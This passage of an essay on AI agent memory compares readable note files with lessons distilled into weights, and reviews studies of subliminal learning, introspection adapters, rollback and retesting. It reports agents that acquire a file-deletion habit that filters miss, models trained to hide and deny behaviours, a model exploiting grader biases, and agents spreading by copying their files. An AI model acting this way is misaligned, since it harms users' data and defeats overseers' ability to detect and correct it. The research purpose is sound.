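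In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on website tasks when researchers removed its lessons, but about as well as before when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols. The presence of text in that part of the context seemed to help more than its content. A supervisor could therefore delete "Skip the slow test" and find that the agent still skips the test, because it had been doing so for another reason.

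The finding also reveals a limitation in the same group's work on harmful requests. The control in that work replaced the notes with longer instructions rather than scrambled notes, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the notes' content.

These results weaken the first premise, but the method behind them shows an advantage of text, since anyone who can edit the file can test whether the agent is using a note. Success rates are also a coarse measure, because an agent could take different steps and reach the same score.

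Readability depends on more than the storage format. In *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post of the LessWrong series, Subramani and colleagues ask whether people can see how the agent finds a memory, whether they can detach it from the model, and whether the agent mentions it when reasoning. A plain-text note is only partly readable if the agent finds it through an opaque search and never mentions it.

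### Files are easier to copy

Notes have one safety disadvantage that weights mostly don't have. If everything an agent has learned is in a few text files, another agent can pick it all up by reading them. Subramani and colleagues discuss agents that might spread by copying the files that define their personality and starting new agents with those files in context. Such an agent wouldn't need to steal weights. A 20,000-token notes file is less than 100 kilobytes, while the weights of Llama-3-70B are 140 gigabytes.

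The gap is smaller for adapters, which may take only tens of megabytes, but adapters are less portable than notes. The portability of notes helps a developer who changes models, but it also helps harmful notes spread.

Subramani and colleagues still worry more about harmful values spreading through shared memories that people can't read. A supervisor who finds a copied file can at least read it and search other machines for the same text. Restricting which files an agent may read and send would reduce the risk further. Distilling the notes wouldn't reduce it unless the developer also deleted them or blocked the agent's access to them.

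### Keeping the text after training

A developer could distil the notes and keep the originals, as Letta proposes. This would seem to leave overseers a readable record without losing the benefits of distillation. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes such hybrid systems. The Oxford post likewise proposes detailed logs of what a model learned after release.

An archive would help a great deal. If the debugging agent started to skip tests, its developer could search the archive, find the note and see which night's training included it. The developer could also use the archive to get ideas for what to test before deployment. But the archive records what the teacher read, and the student may have learned something else. In the mathematics experiments of Hao and colleagues, for example, students improved even when the teacher's context held wrong solutions or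 solutions to other problems, so an archive of those texts would misrepresent what the students had learned.

Editing the saved notes doesn't change the student either. If someone deleted "Skip the slow test" from every file, the student would still skip the test. The notes help control the agent before distillation, but afterwards they are evidence of how it came to behave as it does, and their value depends on how closely the student followed them.

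### Choosing what stays in text

Subramani and colleagues expect developers to use both text and weights as memory, since some experience is more efficient to store in weights, but they want as much as possible to stay in files that people can edit. One of their suggestions is to put the updates that matter most for safety into a prompt and train the rest into the weights. The suggestion draws on a method by Biddulph and Carroll, in which a second model reads an agent's attempts and scores, then proposes better standing instructions. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that the method performs worse than weight-based reinforcement learning and that one prompt may not hold every useful strategy.

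For the debugging agent, the habit of printing the loaded settings could go into the weights, while rules about which tests it may skip and when it must ask the user would stay in the file. But Lin and colleagues found that an order stored in the weights could override what was in the model's context. A trained habit of finishing quickly might similarly override a written rule to run the slow test, so the developer would have to check after every update that the agent still follows the file.

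## Whether distilled updates can be inspected and reversed

Suppose the debugging agent has trained on the note "Skip the slow test", and its developer wants to know what else changed and how to undo it. The developer could search the records behind the update, get the changed model to describe itself, or restore older weights. Limits on the training could also have kept the damage small. These measures recover some of the control a supervisor has over a notes file, but researchers have tested them mostly on simple behaviours they planted themselves.

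### Keeping the records behind each update

A full archive of one update would hold the trajectories, the lessons, the teacher's context and the text the student trained on. Storing it would cost almost nothing, since a million tokens is about 4 megabytes of text. Searching it would take more work and would help only if the student learned what the text is about.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from teacher to student through training text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment under many more settings:

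1. The teacher gets a system prompt telling it that it loves a certain animal. It then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without that prompt, trains a LoRA adapter on 10,000 of the answers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

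When the animal was a wolf, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%.

This experiment has the form of off-policy context distillation without soft labels, with the system prompt as the privileged context and the number lists as practice tasks. The effect can therefore occur in context distillation, at least when the context is one strong preference and the practice tasks are unrelated to it. No one appears to have published a test for the effect when the context is lessons from an agent's own work.

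An archive would still help here, because the saved system prompt mentions wolves. It helps less when the trait comes from the teacher's weights. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks until it usually deleted things when it could. This teacher wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing files, and software discarded every plan containing a word related to deletion. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining plans. The researchers then gave it 100 tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file. These are the percentages of trials in which the model chose a destructive action first:

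| Training of the student | One written plan | Step by step, with tools running |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Plans from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Plans from a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Plans from the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 |

The second and third rows suggest that part of the rise came from the plans' format, which goes straight to an action. That part nearly vanished when the agents could investigate first, but most of the deleting teacher's effect remained. Another language model, told to look for any hint of deletion, removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the students stayed about as destructive. The size of the effect was unpredictable, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in three training runs.

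Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the trait. The filter had discarded 39–84% of the deleting teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that remained might itself have conveyed information about the trait. But with larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and the trait was still transmitted.

### Why the starting model matters

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. A short calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change d, and J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any practice input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. One small step of training on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

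Δ = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and d is

d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. If d also contains a habit of deleting files, the student can pick up some of that habit. The argument fails for models that started from different weights, because the same J no longer describes both.

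*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a single step from the shared starting point. The theory also doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs only in its prompt, because then d is zero.

Context distillation normally meets the condition, as in the self-distillation that Hao and colleagues study. Having the student write the training text does not protect against this either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used on-policy distillation with fine-tuned teachers. After about 5,000 samples, every student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than a comparison student did, with median increases of 0.09 to 0.31.

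The effect is also fragile, at least for animal preferences. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at an intermediate adapter rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. For the adapter that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time, removing the usual system prompt lowered the rate to 12.9%. They conclude that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. But many distillation methods use LoRA. Dang and colleagues also used it for all their students, so it isn't clear whether training all the weights would have prevented the deletion habit.

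### Getting the model to describe its own change

A developer who can't trust the records could try to read the weight change itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known new behaviour. They then trained a single extra adapter A that gets any of these copies to describe its behaviour when asked:

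L(A) = average over i of −log p(yᵢ | q), computed with weights θ₀ + τᵢ + A

Here θ₀ is the original weights, τᵢ is the change in copy i, q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the right answer. If the training generalises, A also works on a copy whose behaviour nobody knows.

In the first test, each copy brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. Across 100 new copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 when the copies were asked without it. In the second test, each copy had trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, and answers with the adapter scored 4.22 for stating the headline.

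However, the adapter for topics scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the adapter for headlines scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it failed in all 100 cases for each of five models. They suggest that a model can name a behaviour by partly producing it, but would have to work backwards from its own detector to name what triggers the behaviour. This is a serious gap for the debugging agent's developer, who needs to know when the agent skips the test, not only that it does.

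In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained this kind of adapter on hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with far more varied behaviours among them. They made most of the copies by prompting the original model to behave in some way and then fine-tuning it on the outputs, a procedure close to context distillation. Their main test used 56 other models, each trained to have a concerning behaviour and to deny it. An automated investigator made ten guesses about each model's behaviour. At least one was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

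The adapter did worse on a model with many connected behaviours, which had been trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of these biases, but never its underlying aim of getting high scores. If the debugging agent combined several sensible lessons into a general preference for finishing quickly, an adapter might likewise reveal some of the lessons but miss the preference. Shenoy and colleagues also found that adapters often report behaviours a model doesn't have.

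Unplanned side effects are even harder to detect. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models published for ordinary purposes. They measured whether each had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 areas, such as fraud, and trained adapters to report the change. On new models and new areas, their best adapter was right 56.3% of the time for one model family and 51.9% for another. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have been right 48.4% and 51.0% of the time.

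Subliminal traits may be easier to detect inside the model than in the training text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that adding one direction to the original model's internal state was enough to produce the trait, and removing it eliminated nearly all the effect. A developer who found such a direction would still have to work out what it meant.

Most of the work on these adapters comes at the start, when someone has to make and label hundreds or thousands of altered models. A finished adapter takes little compute to run, so it could screen every nightly update. But it works only on descendants of one base model, so the developer has to start again with each new base model.

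### Taking an update back

Restoring saved weights is the surest way to undo an update, because it brings back the exact model that somebody tested. Saving all of Llama-3-70B's weights for 180 nights would take about 25 terabytes, whereas adapters of 50 megabytes each would take 9 gigabytes. A bigger drawback than storage is that the agent loses every later update. If the lesson about the slow test entered the weights on night 3 and nobody noticed until night 180, the developer would have to return to night 2 and repeat the other 177 updates. At the $200 per training run assumed earlier, that would cost $35,400, not including tests.

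Removing only the third night's adapter seems easier. If each night adds an adapter on top of the earlier ones, the weights after night n are

Wₙ = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ

and the developer can subtract B₃A₃ exactly. But the later adapters trained with B₃A₃ in place. They may depend on it or may have strengthened the same habit, and the remaining combination is one that nobody has trained or tested. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other drawbacks of separate adapters. Software can choose the wrong one for a job, merged adapters can conflict, and behaviour can still drift over time.

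Deleting the note from the archive wouldn't change the student. According to the survey, training spreads the effect of an experience over many weights, so it is hard to tell which part of the change to remove.

The habit might survive even a full rebuild. Suppose the developer restores the weights from night 2, deletes the note and retrains on the logs from nights 4 to 180. The agent that wrote those logs skipped the slow test. A filter could remove the passages where it did so, but Dang and colleagues' student models picked up a habit from similarly filtered records. As in their work, the new student would start from the same model as the agent that wrote the logs. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a distilled lesson persists in later rounds after it is deleted.

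A safer rebuild would have the restored model write new practice text with only the approved lessons in its context. This takes more computation and would lose anything useful in the later logs that isn't in a lesson. The archive should therefore also record which version of the model wrote each log.

### Limiting how far an update can go

The earlier proposal for a limit on distance from the tested model would reject an update after training. A penalty during training can keep the distance small in the first place. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add one to ordinary fine-tuning:

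loss = task loss + λ KL( original model ‖ student )

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. They tested five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using teachers with a system prompt about an animal. These are average changes in percentage points:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the teacher's animal, after training on number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
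| Naming the teacher's animal, after training on mathematics solutions | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Accuracy in mathematics | +23.0 | +22.2 |

So on average, the penalty removed most of the trait and reduced the skill only slightly. The reduction was larger in one Llama model, whose gain in mathematics fell from 34.8 to 27.5 points. The figures for animals are averaged over all of training, which favours a method that restrains the trait mainly in the early part. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a penalty at the start worked better than one at the end, after the student had begun to acquire the trait.

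A penalty suits side effects better than bad lessons. If λ stayed constant, the best student would give each action the probability

(teacher + λ × original) / (1 + λ)

In the mail service example, the original model printed the loaded settings 25% of the time and the teacher did so 90% of the time. With λ = 1, the student would do so 57.5% of the time. If the original model skipped the slow test 5% of the time and the teacher skipped it 90% of the time, the student would still skip it 47.5% of the time. The penalty limits the good change as well as the bad one, and if λ falls to zero, the student can eventually learn both.

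The penalty also applies only to the text in the training set. A developer could add safety questions to the set to protect behaviour on other requests, but the original model must process them too, so each addition takes some computing.

### Testing again after every update

Testing the new model's behavior would have exposed the students that deleted files, which the word filter and the second language model both missed. Finding rarer problems takes many tasks. If an update makes the agent misbehave on 1% of relevant tasks, a test with 100 of them will miss the problem 37% of the time, and one with 300 will miss it 5% of the time. At 50 cents a task, 300 safety tasks cost $150 per update, or $27,000 over 180 nights, in addition to the cost of testing whether the agent does its job.

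The tests also have to use the same setup as the deployed agent. A developer who tested Nief and colleagues' student model without its usual system prompt would have missed most of its bias toward wolves.

Results from one training run may not apply to the next, even if the data hardly change. When Dang and colleagues removed one plan from a student model's training set and retrained it, the student's rate of destructive choices rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. They attribute this to random variation between runs. A developer who deletes a bad record and retrains therefore has to repeat all the tests.

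Passing a test after one update doesn't show how later updates will change a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed in 2026 that evaluators study long sequences of updates. A copy of the agent would learn over many sessions in a simulated workplace, and a second model would train on the records to predict how the agent's behaviour changes. The developer could pause or reverse the learning when the predictions became unreliable. The method would require months of simulated work and might be impossible, because small differences in early experience could produce very different agents.

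### Keeping safety lessons as text

A developer can avoid some of these costs by keeping safety rules in the notes file instead of distilling them. Including 1,000 tokens of rules at every step of 1,000 tasks, each with 50 steps, would cost $100 at the earlier prices, or about $12 if the provider caches the rules during each task.

Some evidence suggests that written rules still work after a bad update. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, such as one about an account under a legal hold, Dang and colleagues' student models acted destructively in at most 3% of trials in all but one configuration, where the rate was 14.1%. This result is more encouraging than Lin and colleagues' finding that a stored order could override the contents of a model's context, but it comes from only 20 tasks, each of which stated its prohibition plainly. A general rule in a long file might be easier to overlook.

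Designs that combine text and weights also need a rule for when the two conflict. The survey of agent memory lists this as an open question, along with when a lesson should move to more durable storage and where a developer can roll back a bad update.

Some safety researchers want text memory to become established before weight updates are common. Once companies have built tools to share and debug readable memories, a method that stores experience in weights would have to offer a larger benefit to be worth the switch. They also suggest scoring learning methods on how readable their memories are, as well as on how well they work, but acknowledge that such a score might draw attention to small differences instead of the important one between text and weights. They want developers to train a model's character firmly enough that later fine-tuning can't easily override it. Because better text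 memory would also make agents more capable, they advise caution about work that could speed up AI development overall.
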